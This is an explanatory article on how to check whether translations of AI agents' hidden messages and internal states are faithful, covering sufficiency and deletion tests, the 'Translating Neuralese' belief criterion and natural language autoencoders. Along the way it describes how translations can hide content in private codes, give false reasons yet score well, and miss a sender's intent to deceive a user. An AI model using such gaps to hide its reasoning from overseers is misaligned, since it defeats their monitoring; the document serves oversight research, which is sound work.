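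This comparison tests whether the text informs a reader, which is closer to what an overseer needs than a test of whether the text was necessary. But it covers only the answer. A reader could correctly predict C from an argument that leaves out the user's hint.

Lanham and colleagues describe their tests as layers of defence, each of which can rule out one kind of failure, and never intended any of them as proof of faithfulness. That description is fair, and we should expect no more from the tests after adapting them to messages.

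### Cutting a message in an invented code

An experimenter could deliver only the first symbol of a message, then the first two, and so on, and record the receiver's choice each time. This shows when the choice is settled, but like a swap, it can't test a translation because it doesn't involve one.

Cutting the translation instead doesn't help, because the English may not follow the order of the symbols. The first half of the translation may include something from the end of the message.

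To test the translation, the experimenter has to use the partial text in the way Boppana and colleagues did, with a translator added:

1. Deliver the first k symbols and record the receiver's choice, a_k.
2. Give the translator the same k symbols, without the rest of the message or the receiver's choice. It produces a new translation, t_k.
3. Give a predictor the receiver's task and t_k. Record P(a_k given t_k), the probability that it assigns to the choice the receiver made.

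The score is the average of these probabilities over all the cuts, compared with the average when the predictor has no translation.

Suppose the scout now sends five symbols from an invented code to the receiver that must choose between doors A, B and C. After two symbols, the receiver knows only that there is a guard at door B, so it avoids that door. The third symbol means that the guard has left, and the last two concern the corridor camera.

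Two translators work on the message. The careful one reports what the symbols so far convey. The guessing one has learned that scouts usually report that door B is unguarded, so it fills in that ending as soon as it sees the first symbol. The last two columns give the probability that the predictor assigns to the receiver's choice.

| Symbols delivered | Receiver's choice | Careful translation | Guessing translation | Prediction, careful | Prediction, guessing |
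|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (0.40) | "A guard..." | "The guard has left door B." | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 2 | A (0.50) | "A guard is at door B." | "The guard has left door B." | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 3 | B (0.80) | "The guard has left door B." | "The guard has left door B." | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 4 | B (0.90) | "The guard has left door B. Switch off..." | "The guard has left door B. Switch off the camera." | 0.90 | 0.90 |
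| 5 | B (0.90) | "The guard has left door B. Switch off the corridor camera." | "The guard has left door B. Switch off the corridor camera." | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Early answering alone shows that the choice settles at the third symbol. The average prediction is 0.72 with the careful translations, 0.56 with the guessing ones and 0.33 with no translation. Nearly all the information comes from the first two cuts, where the average is 0.45 with the careful translations and 0.05 with the guessing ones. The experimenter should therefore report the cuts before the choice settles separately, or a long run of uninformative later cuts will hide this difference.

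Both translators gave the same translation of the complete message, so no test on that message could have told them apart. The guessing translator would be wrong whenever a scout had unusual news, and the cut versions reveal this before any such message arrives. For the test to be fair, the translator should be allowed to say that a fragment is too short to interpret, just as the reader in Boppana and colleagues' experiment could decline to name an answer.

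Like other tests based on the receiver's choice of door, this one would still miss a false reason, such as the fire, or an omission, such as the camera.

### Where cutting fails

A model that writes a chain of thought processes its own unfinished text at every step, so a partial chain is a normal input. The sudden demand for an answer is still slightly unnatural, and Boppana and colleagues suggest this may be why, in smaller models, forced answers were less accurate than answers read directly from the internal states. A receiver trained only on five-symbol messages has never received a fragment, so its choice of door A after two symbols may be due to the unfamiliar input and not to what the symbols mean.

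For a small code, the experimenter could avoid fragments by collecting real messages that begin with the same two symbols and delivering them whole. If the receiver chooses door B after 40% of them, the first two symbols do not determine the choice. The receiver sees only familiar inputs, but this method measures what the opening symbols usually lead to, so the experimenter would have to judge the translator on whether its English conveys the same uncertainty. The method also requires many messages with the same opening, and these become rare as k grows.

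Messages made of hidden states are harder to cut, because the later states already reflect the earlier tokens. *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relies on this and sends only the last 64 hidden states of the sender's message. With four models, its average score was at least 2.4 points higher than that of text or LatentMAS.

Suppose that a receiver of a complete hidden message changes its choice only when the last few positions arrive. If the message were a code, this would suggest that the decisive symbol came last, but the last few hidden states may simply summarise earlier facts in a form that the receiver reads more easily. Cutting from the beginning as well as from the end would help. If either half of the message alone leads to the same choice, the position at which the choice settles is weak evidence of where the content is.

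Compressed messages leave even less to cut. Du and colleagues trained a sender to compress its hidden messages into as few as eight positions while the agents remained competitive at their task. An eight-position message allows only seven partial versions, and a single position may contain several facts, so a translator could get one fact right and miss the others at every cut.

When training their receiver, Du and colleagues often kept only the first part of a hidden message and replaced the rest with ordinary text representations of the same plan. The receiver was therefore trained on mixed messages, but not on short ones. An experimenter could make fragments less unfamiliar to it by keeping the first part of a message and filling the rest with text from an unrelated plan. That would remove the content of the ending and keep a familiar format, but the unrelated text might mislead the receiver,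 as swapped messages do.

A translator may also read the wrong thing from a hidden fragment. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, examined a model's hidden states just before it named a wrong option in its reasoning. Given Qwen3.5-4B's states, a small trained reader identified the upcoming option 96.6% of the time. A second reader, trained to find the final answer, was right 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. The pattern reversed in a different set-up with Qwen3-8B, where the final answer was much easier to read than the next option.

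If the experimenter cuts a hidden message just before the sender mentions door C in order to reject it, the translation may mention "door C". The predictor will probably be wrong about the receiver, even though the translator correctly reported something in the hidden state. A low score at one cut is therefore weak evidence against a translator, and the experimenter should average over many messages and cutting points.

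### Mistakes, filler and paraphrase in messages

Adding mistakes would suit translations well, since a faithful translation has to keep the sender's errors. Lanham and colleagues had a language model invent errors in English, and judged at least 80% of them plausible. But nobody can do that when the message is an unreadable code or list of hidden states. It is easier to give the sender a false fact and let it write the message itself.

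Garcia's result is a reason to interpret the receiver's response carefully. If the scout's message ends by recommending door B, the receiver may follow that recommendation and ignore an altered report about the guard. The experimenter might then conclude that the guard did not belong in the translation, even though the message included that report. It would be better to alter facts in several parts of the message and check separately whether the translation reports each one.

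Testing with filler adds little because swapped and irrelevant messages already show whether the receiver benefits from getting any message at all. Running the re-encoder on a generic translation is the same kind of test.

Paraphrasing addresses a problem that cutting cannot detect. A translator and a re-encoder that learn together might develop a private code within English, in which the choice between "left" and "departed", or the position of a comma, carries information that a human reader would miss. The receiver would then behave correctly and the translation would appear sufficient, even if its visible meaning was incomplete or false.

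To check for this, the experimenter has another model paraphrase the translation before the re-encoder reads it. The paraphrasing model should not see the message or the receiver's task, because it could then repair the translation by solving the task. Lanham and colleagues withheld the question from their paraphrasing model for this reason. If the receiver behaves differently after the paraphrase, the original wording may have carried some of the content. This check has an obvious use in testing natural language autoencoders.

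Lanham and colleagues also avoided paraphrasing whole chains, because the last sentences almost always state the answer and any competent paraphrase would preserve it. Similarly, if a translation says "take door B", the receiver will still take door B even if paraphrasing has destroyed a hidden instruction about the camera. The experimenter should therefore record several behaviours, including later ones, or compare the re-encoded message directly with the original.

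A translation can pass this check and still be false, since the story about the fire keeps its meaning when paraphrased. Failing the check doesn't prove that the translation hides content, because the paraphrasing model may have dropped a number or turned "probably" into "certainly", and the receiver would have been right to react. The experimenter can estimate how often this happens by paraphrasing messages that people wrote in plain English, which should contain no private code. If paraphrasing changes the receiver's behaviour much more often for the translator's English than for these messages, hidden content becomes the more likely explanation.

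## Translating Neuralese: judging a translation by the belief it produces

A translation can lead the receiver to the right choice for a false reason, and tests based only on that choice won't detect the error. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein compared the receiver's beliefs instead. "Neuralese" is their name for the lists of numbers that trained agents send each other. They count a message and an English phrase as having the same meaning if both lead a receiver to the same belief about the world. They took this test from linguistic research on meaning, not from research on explanations.

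### Belief or action

Andreas, Dragan and Klein illustrate the choice between belief and action with a small game. The sender knows which of three shapes is the target, and the receiver has to pull a lever labelled "large" or "small" to match the target's size. One language names each shape, while the other has only the words "few" and "many", for the number of sides.

If the target is a hexagon, "many" gives the receiver the most accurate belief about it. But the hexagon is large, and "few" is the only word that reliably makes users of the two-word language pull the "large" lever. A translator optimized only for the receiver's action would therefore say "few", even though it is false. "Few" would also score higher on a sufficiency test. *Translating Neuralese* chooses "many" because its translations are meant to help people understand the agents as well as work with them.

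### How the criterion works

Let m be the message, t a candidate phrase, s a situation the sender might be in, and c what the receiver can already see. By Bayes' rule, an ideal receiver that reads m would assign s this probability:

P(s given m, c) = P(m given s) × P(s given c) / (the sum of the same product over all possible situations)

A situation becomes more probable if the sender would be likely to send m in it. Replacing m with t in the same formula gives the belief the phrase t would produce, based on how likely people are to say it in each situation.

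To compare the two beliefs, the team uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical:

KL = sum over s of P(s given m, c) × ln [P(s given m, c) / P(s given t, c)]

Receivers who see different things can form different beliefs from the same phrase, so the final score averages the KL divergence over contexts, giving the most weight to those where both m and t are likely. The best translation is the phrase with the lowest score.

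Most games have too many possible situations to add up, so the team estimates the score by sampling:

1. Draw a situation for the sender and a context for the receiver from the game.
2. Draw several other sender situations that fit what the receiver sees.
3. For each of these situations, calculate how likely the sender would be to send m and how likely a person would be to say t. Rescaled to add up to 1, these numbers give two small belief tables.
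4. Calculate the KL divergence between the two tables, then repeat with new draws and average.

The probabilities for the agent come from a network trained to imitate its messages, and those for people come from a network trained on what people said about the same situations.

### Two translations, one door

In an invented version of the three-door example, the receiver considers three situations, which are equally likely before any message arrives. Door B is the best choice in the first two but not in the third. The receiver's confidence in door B is the total probability of the first two situations.

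| Situation | After the message | After "The guard has left door B" | After "Doors A and C are on fire" | With no translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard gone from B, no fire | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Fires at A and C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Guard at B, no fire | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Confidence in door B | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Sufficiency | – | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
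| KL divergence from the message | – | 0.02 | 2.43 | 0.70 |

Both translations lead the receiver to door B with the same confidence, so they get the same sufficiency score, f(m) − f(t). The KL divergence is more than 100 times larger for the story about the fire. That story is worse than no translation by KL divergence, but much better by sufficiency. The ranking by KL divergence is clearly better for an overseer.

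Both translations omit the instruction about the corridor camera, but the table doesn't show this because none of its situations mentions the camera. Suppose each situation came in two versions, with the camera on or off. If the message made the receiver certain that the camera was on, a translation that left the two versions equally likely would add ln 2, or about 0.69, to its KL divergence. The test can therefore detect omissions only about matters that the experimenter has included in the list of situations.

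Sufficiency and the belief test both replace the message with its translation and compare the effects. Sufficiency compares the receiver's confidence in one action, while the belief test compares probabilities for every situation on the list. The belief test also deletes nothing, so it creates no out-of-distribution inputs.

### Colours, birds and driving

"Translating Neuralese" tests the criterion in three games, with agents whose messages are each 64 numbers long. In the colour game, both players see two colours and the sender has to indicate one of them. The bird game uses photographs of birds instead of colours. In the driving game, two cars that cannot see each other have to reach their destinations without colliding.

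The translator chose from a fixed list of English phrases. For colours, the list was single words from a large set of colour names. For birds, it was the 50 most frequent two-word phrases in written descriptions. For driving, it was every message that online workers sent each other more than three times while playing 382 games in pairs. They sent more than 2,000 messages, each one to three words long.

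To score a translation, the team had a receiver read it and guess which of two situations the sender was in. For translations into English, the receiver was a simple model of a human reader, whose guesses matched real people's 83% of the time on colours and 77% on the other games. The team compared the belief criterion with choosing a phrase at random and with a "direct" method borrowed from ordinary machine translation. The direct method picks the phrase that people most often use in the situations where the agent sends the message. The table gives the share of correct guesses, combining results from *Translating Neuralese* and the team's slides for the paper.

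| Sender and receiver | Translation | Colours | Birds | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent to agent | None | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Person to person | None | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Agent to person | Random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Agent to person | Direct | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Agent to person | Belief | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Person to agent | Random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Person to agent | Direct | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
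| Person to agent | Belief | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The belief criterion did best in every comparison. On colours, the simulated reader did slightly better with translated agent messages (0.86) than with human ones (0.83). "Translating Neuralese" concludes that the agents had found a better strategy than people use and that translation preserved it. The direct method does worse because it favours common phrases over informative ones. For example, if most drivers in a certain position say "in the intersection", the method might choose that phrase even when the agent's message gives its exact move.

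On driving, however, 0.57 is barely better than chance, and an overseer who read these translations would learn little about where the car was. The guessing game is also an easy test, because a translation only has to separate two situations. For example, "olive" is enough to tell a green from a pink, even if it leaves out everything else in the message.

"Translating Neuralese" also measured behaviour in the driving task, by replaying a person's recorded moves and translating that person's messages for an agent driving the other car. The average reward was 1.54 with belief translations, 1.49 with direct translations and 1.35 with random ones, compared with 1.93 for two agents without translation. But the players completed the task 64% of the time with random phrases, compared with 67% with either of the other methods and 71% for two agents. The players could evidently finish most games without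 understanding each other, so the completion rate was unlikely to show whether a translation was good.

### What the guarantee promises

Andreas, Dragan and Klein prove a limit on how much a translator that ignores the receiver's actions can harm the receiver's performance. If the average KL divergence between message and translation is at most D, and rewards range from 0 to 1, the translation lowers the receiver's expected reward by at most √(2D).

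With D = 0.005, the loss is at most 0.10. The accurate translation in the table of doors has an unrounded D of about 0.017, so its loss is at most 0.18. At D = 0.5 the limit reaches 1, which is the whole range of rewards, so the guarantee no longer excludes any possible loss.

The proof applies to idealised games in which the sender sends one message and the receiver takes one action. The receiver must choose the best action for the belief that the translation produces, and the reward can depend only on that action and on what the two players observe. The team says these conditions do not hold in its real experiments. Because D is an average over contexts, a translation can also stay within the limit and still be badly wrong in a rare context.

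The guarantee also works in only one direction, because similar beliefs lead to similar rewards but similar rewards do not imply similar beliefs. The fire story has a D of 2.43, so the theorem gives no guarantee for it, but the receiver still takes the same door and loses no reward. This direction is the useful one for an overseer, who can choose a translation for the beliefs it produces and also get some assurance about behaviour.

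A second result concerns groups of people who play a game in different ways. For example, some drivers might report their position on the map, and others their position relative to the other car. If one group's messages match the agent's exactly and the other groups' don't, the belief criterion chooses phrases from the matching group, however rare they are. The result requires that different groups don't use the same phrase in the same situation. It is useful for unusual agents, because the direct method would translate their messages into whatever most people say.

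### The ideal receiver and the real one

This test uses the beliefs of an ideal receiver that reasons by Bayes' rule. "Translating Neuralese" acknowledges that neither people nor agents generally work out such beliefs explicitly. Because the calculation never runs the real receiver, it measures what the sender encoded rather than what the receiver acts on.

This is an advantage when the current receiver ignores some of a message's content, as it does with the symbols in the games of Lowe and colleagues. The belief criterion could have translated those symbols, provided the possible situations included the sender's planned action. But a translation that correctly reports content the receiver never uses could mislead someone who wants to predict the receiver's behaviour.

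*Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations* (Andreas and Klein, 2017) used the real receiver's choices to compare messages with English. The sender saw up to 20 objects, some of them marked, and the receiver had to identify the marked ones from a message of 64 numbers. People had described the same marked sets in English. If the receiver and the English description both pick out the right objects, they agree on that scene whatever the message means. For example, "the red ones" and "the circles" pick out the same objects in a scene where the red objects are the only circles.

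Andreas and Klein therefore gave the receiver the same message with many other scenes, each a set of objects, and compared its choices with those the English description implied. The two agreed on 92% of individual objects and on every object in 63% of scenes. For 35% of messages, they agreed on every object in every scene. The corresponding figures for a rule that selected only exact copies of the original marked objects were 74%, 27% and 5%.

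This amounts to repeating a sufficiency test in many contexts, and even without a belief table, it could show that the fire story is false. An experimenter could give the scout's message to a receiver that must decide whether to carry a fire extinguisher, or whether it can safely walk past door B. The message and the false translation would then lead to different actions. The receiver must be able to handle the new contexts, which was easy for Andreas and Klein because all their scenes were of the same kind.

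They also found a fixed mathematical operation that turned a message into its negation. After the operation, the receiver's choices matched the negated English description on 97% of objects. One could therefore also check a translator by applying the operation to a message and seeing whether the translation changes from, say, "red" to "not red".

### How two studies from 2025 score translations

More recent translators of invented codes produce longer and more varied English, but they are scored mainly by comparison with a reference text or the original scene. *Neural Babel* (UniReps, 2025) builds on Andreas and Klein's game, with scenes of five objects and 72 possible rules, such as "red and circle" or "not red". The sender compresses its rule into 12 numbers, which the receiver uses to classify objects with 99.56% accuracy. A separate network, trained on about 1.4 million examples labelled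 with the correct rule, translates the numbers into a rule of up to three words.

The translator's success depends greatly on the definition of a correct translation:

| Condition for success | All translations | Well-formed rules only |
|---|---|---|
| Same words as the original rule | 38.17% | – |
| Selects the same objects in this scene | 43.24% | 70.81% |
| Includes all the selected objects, perhaps with others | 51.44% | 84.23% |

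Only 61% of the translations were well-formed rules, which UniReps attributes to a translator that predicts each word independently. The first of the three conditions is too strict if two wordings mean the same thing. The second has the weakness Andreas and Klein identified, since two rules can select the same objects in one scene and different objects in the next. The third is weaker still, because "not red" passes in any scene without red objects. Checking each translated rule in many scenes would be a better measure and need no new data.

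Even the original rule is an uncertain standard for faithfulness. After the team subtracted what all messages had in common, messages for the same rule had an average similarity of only 0.246, where 1 means pointing in exactly the same direction. UniReps infers that the messages also contain other information, perhaps about the particular scene, which a translation that reproduced the rule perfectly might leave out.

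Levy and colleagues had no correct translations to learn from, so they trained a system on English captions and agents' messages without pairing the two, partly by translating in both directions and checking that the original came back. One of their main scores was BLEU, which counts the word sequences a translation shares with human captions, on a scale from 0 to 100. Translations scored 6.1 to 9.2, depending on the game, compared with almost zero for messages from untrained agents. The same method scored 5.65 on Chinese captions, so the low scores don't mean that the agents' messages were especially hard to translate.

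Levy and colleagues also used an automatic score for how well a text fits a picture. Real captions scored 0.29, translations of the trained agents' messages 0.18 to 0.19, and translations of the untrained agents' random messages 0.15. Translations of meaningless messages therefore scored about half as high as real captions, and translations of meaningful ones closed less than a third of the remaining gap. Some translations added objects that weren't in the picture, such as "and a mouse" at the end of an otherwise reasonable description. The researchers suspect the translator was padding its output to the usual length of a caption. A belief test would penalise this addition directly, because it would shift a reader's belief towards pictures with mice.

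For future work, they propose translating a message into English and back into the code, then having the receiver judge whether the result preserves the details. That would test the link from translation to receiver, but it would not rule out a private code between translator and re-encoder.

### What survives with language-model agents

The 2017 method needs a model of the beliefs that messages produce, a known set of situations, and a stock of candidate phrases. The candidate phrases are the easiest to replace. The method needed them because it searched for the best one, but an experimenter testing an existing translation can use that translation instead. A language model can write alternatives for comparison.

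Calculating beliefs does not work as well for hidden messages. Andreas, Dragan and Klein added random noise to their agents' messages, which helped spread each message's probability over similar situations. A key-value cache normally has no such noise, and two different inputs almost never produce the same cache. An ideal receiver using Bayes' rule would therefore be certain of the sender's entire input, including its punctuation, and any translation that left something out would score very badly. The real receiver is a more sensible standard. An experimenter could give it either the message or the translation, ask questions such as "Where is the guard?" and "Is anything on fire?", and compare the probabilities of its answers. The choice of questions would limit what the test could find, as a list of situations does.

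Nobody can list every situation that might arise while an agent writes software or negotiates a contract. One substitute is to compare everything a model might write next. *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models* (2023) represents the meaning of a sentence as the distribution of its possible continuations. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) measures the KL divergence between the output distributions of two prompts by sampling outputs from the first prompt and averaging the difference in their log-probability under the two prompts. This requires no list of situations. *Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems* (2026) uses the same kind of divergence to compare a text with a hidden message, and proves that it is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so one can see where in an answer their effects begin to differ.

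The results from Melamed and colleagues also show the danger of using this score to choose translations. They searched for the string whose outputs best matched those of an ordinary prompt, and often found gibberish. For "Describe the star formation process", a garbled string matched more closely, with a divergence of 4.4, than GPT-4's readable reconstruction, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3. Across 100 prompts, strings that the team optimised starting from GPT-4's suggestions beat the original suggestions 92% of the time. Training a translator to minimise such a score could therefore push it away from readable English. The score also penalises harmless differences in wording that affect how a model phrases its reply.

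Comparing outputs is also closer to comparing actions than beliefs. If the receiver only outputs "door B", the message and the fire story will produce nearly the same output distribution. To replace the belief table, the comparison has to cover the receiver's replies to varied questions or its behaviour in varied contexts.

Deception is a harder problem. *reflections on neuralese*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the 2017 method assumes cooperative agents. Suppose a user asks for secure code. The sender might use one hidden message to mean that it will carry out the request faithfully and another to mean that it will deceive the user. Because the request is the same in both cases, a translator that recovers only the situation in which a message was sent would translate both messages the same way.

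The objection is correct for the criterion as published, which defines a situation as what the sender observes. Two messages that are equally likely in every situation produce identical beliefs, whatever the sender intends. The formula would also work if situations included the sender's intentions, but the experimenter would then need messages from senders whose intentions are known. The experimenter could get these by instructing some senders to sabotage the code, though a sender that deceives without instructions might encode its plan differently.

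## Natural language autoencoders: deletion tests on a working translator

An overseer could try to read a sender's intentions from its internal states instead of collecting messages from senders with known intentions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a translator for such states in May 2026 and has used it to look for reasoning that new models do not put into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and test it by deleting claims from its translations. They also released versions for several open models. Other researchers have tested these, and many of the results are unfavourable.

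### From a hidden state to English and back

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it into a code. In a natural language autoencoder, the code is English. The system consists of two modified copies of the language model whose hidden states people want to read, a translator and a re-encoder:

1. The original model reads a text. The experimenter records its hidden state for one token, usually at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.
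2. The translator gets a prompt that asks it to describe a list of numbers, with the hidden state inserted in place of one word. It writes a few short paragraphs.
3. The re-encoder reads only these paragraphs and produces a list of numbers as long as the hidden state.
4. The training procedure measures the squared distance between the original state and the rebuilt one. It adjusts the re-encoder to reduce this distance, and rewards the translator for texts that led to a small one.

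This procedure doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. When the team started from plain copies of the model, some translators began to write garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. The team therefore first trains both copies on guesses from Claude Opus 4.5, which reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model might be thinking about at the end of each one. During the main training, a penalty keeps the translator's writing close to the style it learned from these guesses.

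The reconstruction score compares the rebuilding error with the error from always guessing the average state:

reconstruction score = 1 − (average squared distance between original and rebuilt states) / (average squared distance between original states and their average)

If these two distances are 0.15 and 0.50, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. The warm start typically gives 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished translators for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. A LessWrong post, *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation*, reports 0.712 for Anthropic's public models on held-out data.

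### States in one model and messages between two

The system translates states inside a single model, so applying it to hidden messages between agents is an inference. The main support for it is that such messages are often hidden states too, as in Interlat. Denamganaï also analyses the translator and re-encoder as the two players in a signalling game, the framework researchers use for agents that invent a code.

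Some evidence suggests that translators work on states unlike those they trained on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw good transfer between differently fine-tuned versions of a model, though they did not study it carefully. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's states from each fine-tuned model's states and translated the difference, which revealed the word for most of the models.

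But the translator reads one position, and a message usually has many. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried averaging the states over many positions and translating the average. This made it easier to detect that a model had invented a result, because the signal was present throughout the invented passage, but harder to find a secret word, which the translator could read mainly at one position. An averaged translation of a message could also lose a fact that sits at one position. A key-value cache is a different format and would need its own translator.

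### Reconstruction as a sufficiency test

Reconstruction, like the re-encoder version of sufficiency, f(m) − f(E(t)), tests whether the translation is enough by itself, but it compares m with E(t) directly, without running the receiver. The reconstruction score can therefore reflect content that the receiver ignores, and the experimenter doesn't have to choose which actions to score.

The drawback is that the score treats all differences between states alike, whether or not they affect behaviour. A translator with a score of 0.8 misses 20% of the variance, which could include the instruction about the corridor camera.

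A translation can also score high while giving false reasons. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, imagine a translation claiming that a state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The re-encoder may need only the first claim to find the right state. If the second claim were instead that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new wording changed the rebuilt state. Šekrst and Geld conclude that a text can score well on reconstruction by identifying a state, whether or not it correctly describes what the state does. The story about the fire passes a sufficiency test for a similar reason.

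### Claim deletion as a comprehensiveness test

To test single claims, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted them from the translation one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became:

cost of deleting a claim = error(translation without the claim) − error(full translation)

Like comprehensiveness, the deletion test measures what is lost when the experimenter removes something that is supposed to matter. It avoids the alignment problem, because the experimenter can delete part of the English without knowing which numbers in the state it came from. But the test measures the deletion's effect on the re-encoder, so the result does not show what the original model used. The test also cannot detect omissions, because the experimenter can only delete claims that are in the translation.

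The team ran the translator for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, picked out the claims it could check against the text and judged each one true or false. Deleting true claims increased the error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text's subject increased it more than deleting unrelated false ones. Both results hold in aggregate but are noisy for individual texts, and the team calls the re-encoder a weak check on any single claim.

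Šekrst and Geld argue that even the aggregate result does not measure truth. If it did, false claims should matter equally little whether or not they are on the right subject. The order of the results suggests that the re-encoder responds to how close the words are to the subject, and that true claims matter most because they are usually closest. They also point out that all the deleted claims were about the text the model had read, not what the model was planning or why. Their reading is convincing, and it limits how much claim deletion can help an overseer. A report that the guard has left door C is false but very close to the truth about door B, so deleting it might worsen the reconstruction nearly as much as deleting the correct report.

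Deletion tests could also understate the importance of a repeated claim. One of the team's example translations mentions a rabbit in every paragraph, so deleting one mention would still leave the others for the re-encoder to use.

Accuracy depended heavily on the type of claim. With the Opus 4.6 translator, 64% of claims about a text's theme were right, compared with 28% of claims about named people, places or things and 24% of claims about other details. For a passage on Korean historical records, the translator got the subject right but named a source that the passage did not mention. Claims that reappeared in the translations of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. If a translation of the scout's message were similarly accurate, an overseer could probably trust that the message was about guards and doors, but not the translation's claim about which door.

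Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, used a stricter test on the public translator for Qwen2.5-7B. Because deleting a claim leaves a gap, Dingeto replaced each claim with a false alternative. The translations reconstructed the states well, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But of 1,517 specific claims, only about 2% noticeably affected the reconstruction when replaced. The true share is probably higher, since in a control test the method detected a topic known to be in the state only 28% of the time.

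This is partly because the states contained few specific facts. Small models trained to read the states directly were about a third as accurate on specific facts as on the general subject. The re-encoder may therefore be correct to ignore the specifics, but the translator still includes them in confident wording.

### Content hidden in the wording

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a private code between translator and re-encoder by rewording the translations before the re-encoder read them, much as Lanham and colleagues did with chains of thought. Paraphrasing, shuffling the paragraphs and translating the text into French each lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. These changes should have destroyed any code based on word order or on the choice between English synonyms. Removing contradictions and summarising the text in two or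 three sentences lowered the score substantially, but these changes also remove content, so the larger drops are not clear evidence of a code.

Rewording the translation or putting it into French cannot expose a consistent substitution such as "approve" for "reject", because the re-encoder can still reverse it. A re-encoder that never trained with the translator is a better check, because it hasn't learned to reverse the substitution.

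Dingeto tried this on small models that read texts made from a template, so the correct translation was always known. In all five ordinary training runs, the translator and re-encoder developed codes, in which the translation was false but the re-encoder relied on its exact words. When an independent re-encoder read the same translations, reliance on the coded words fell from 53–89% of cases to 8–23%. The independent re-encoder still relied on true claims, so the drop was not simply due to it being worse at reading translations.

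The evidence from full-sized models is mixed on whether a translator and its re-encoder share private conventions. Denamganaï had the Qwen and Gemma re-encoders read each other's translations and compared how well they could pick the true account of a conversation. On Qwen's translations, Gemma's re-encoder did no worse than Qwen's own. On Gemma's translations, Gemma's re-encoder did better when the candidate accounts were in their original wording, which suggests that it shares some private conventions with its translator. These conventions cannot be the main reason the descriptions were a poor guide to what was said, because Qwen's descriptions had the same problem.

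A translator can also convey a state without explaining it by quoting. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the usual objection to reading internal states in natural language, which is that the translator may just rewrite the text the model was processing. Bazzani and Mossing built a version that reads the states of 12 consecutive tokens, and its translations quoted an average of 11.2 tokens in a row from the text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. A re-encoder they trained on the last 12 tokens of the text, with no translation, scored 0.64, compared with about 0.8 using the 12-token version's translations, so copying could account for much of a good score. An overseer who wants to know what the sender concluded would learn only what the sender had read, even from a perfectly accurate copy.

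### Editing a translation to change behaviour

The best evidence for the translations comes from experiments that put edited versions back into the original model. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had started the second, the translation referred repeatedly to a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrots" to "cheese" and so on, re-encoded both versions, and added the difference between the resulting states to the model's own state. When they added it at sufficient strength, the model stopped using "rabbit" as the rhyme, and roughly half the time it ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house", as intended. Some of the other completions were odd or only partly coherent.

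In this experiment, the edit could simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids that problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the translation made odd answers much more common, even though the edit mentioned no numbers. However, the behaviour was sensitive to small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce the set-up through Anthropic's public API.

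These experiments test the link from translation to receiver, with the original model as the receiver. They are better evidence than a reconstruction score because they change the original model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words point to states that affect the output, but they object to calling such a state a belief, since the model might respond the same way to a plain instruction.

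Adding a difference is also easier than replacing the message, because any error common to the two rebuilt states cancels out. The team tried the harder version with the couplet, replacing the model's state at the end of the line with the one rebuilt from the edited translation. This did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. It consistently changed the rhyme in the older Haiku 3.5, using a translator for the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The replacement may have failed in Opus because the plan was also stored in other layers or at other tokens. It may also have failed because a close copy does not always work in place of the original, as Deng and colleagues found with caches.

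### A translator that started from false statements

An independent replication on Qwen2.5-7B, which Denamganaï cites, tested how much the truth of the translations depends on the warm start. The experimenters trained one translator normally. For the other translator's warm start, they told Claude to write statements that were related to each text but entirely false, and they left the rest of the training unchanged. Another Claude model then judged both translators' claims on 1,000 new texts.

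| Measure | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction score after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Reconstruction score after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second translator ended with almost the same score although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Full training made the second translator's claims slightly more plausible and the normal translator's claims much less plausible.

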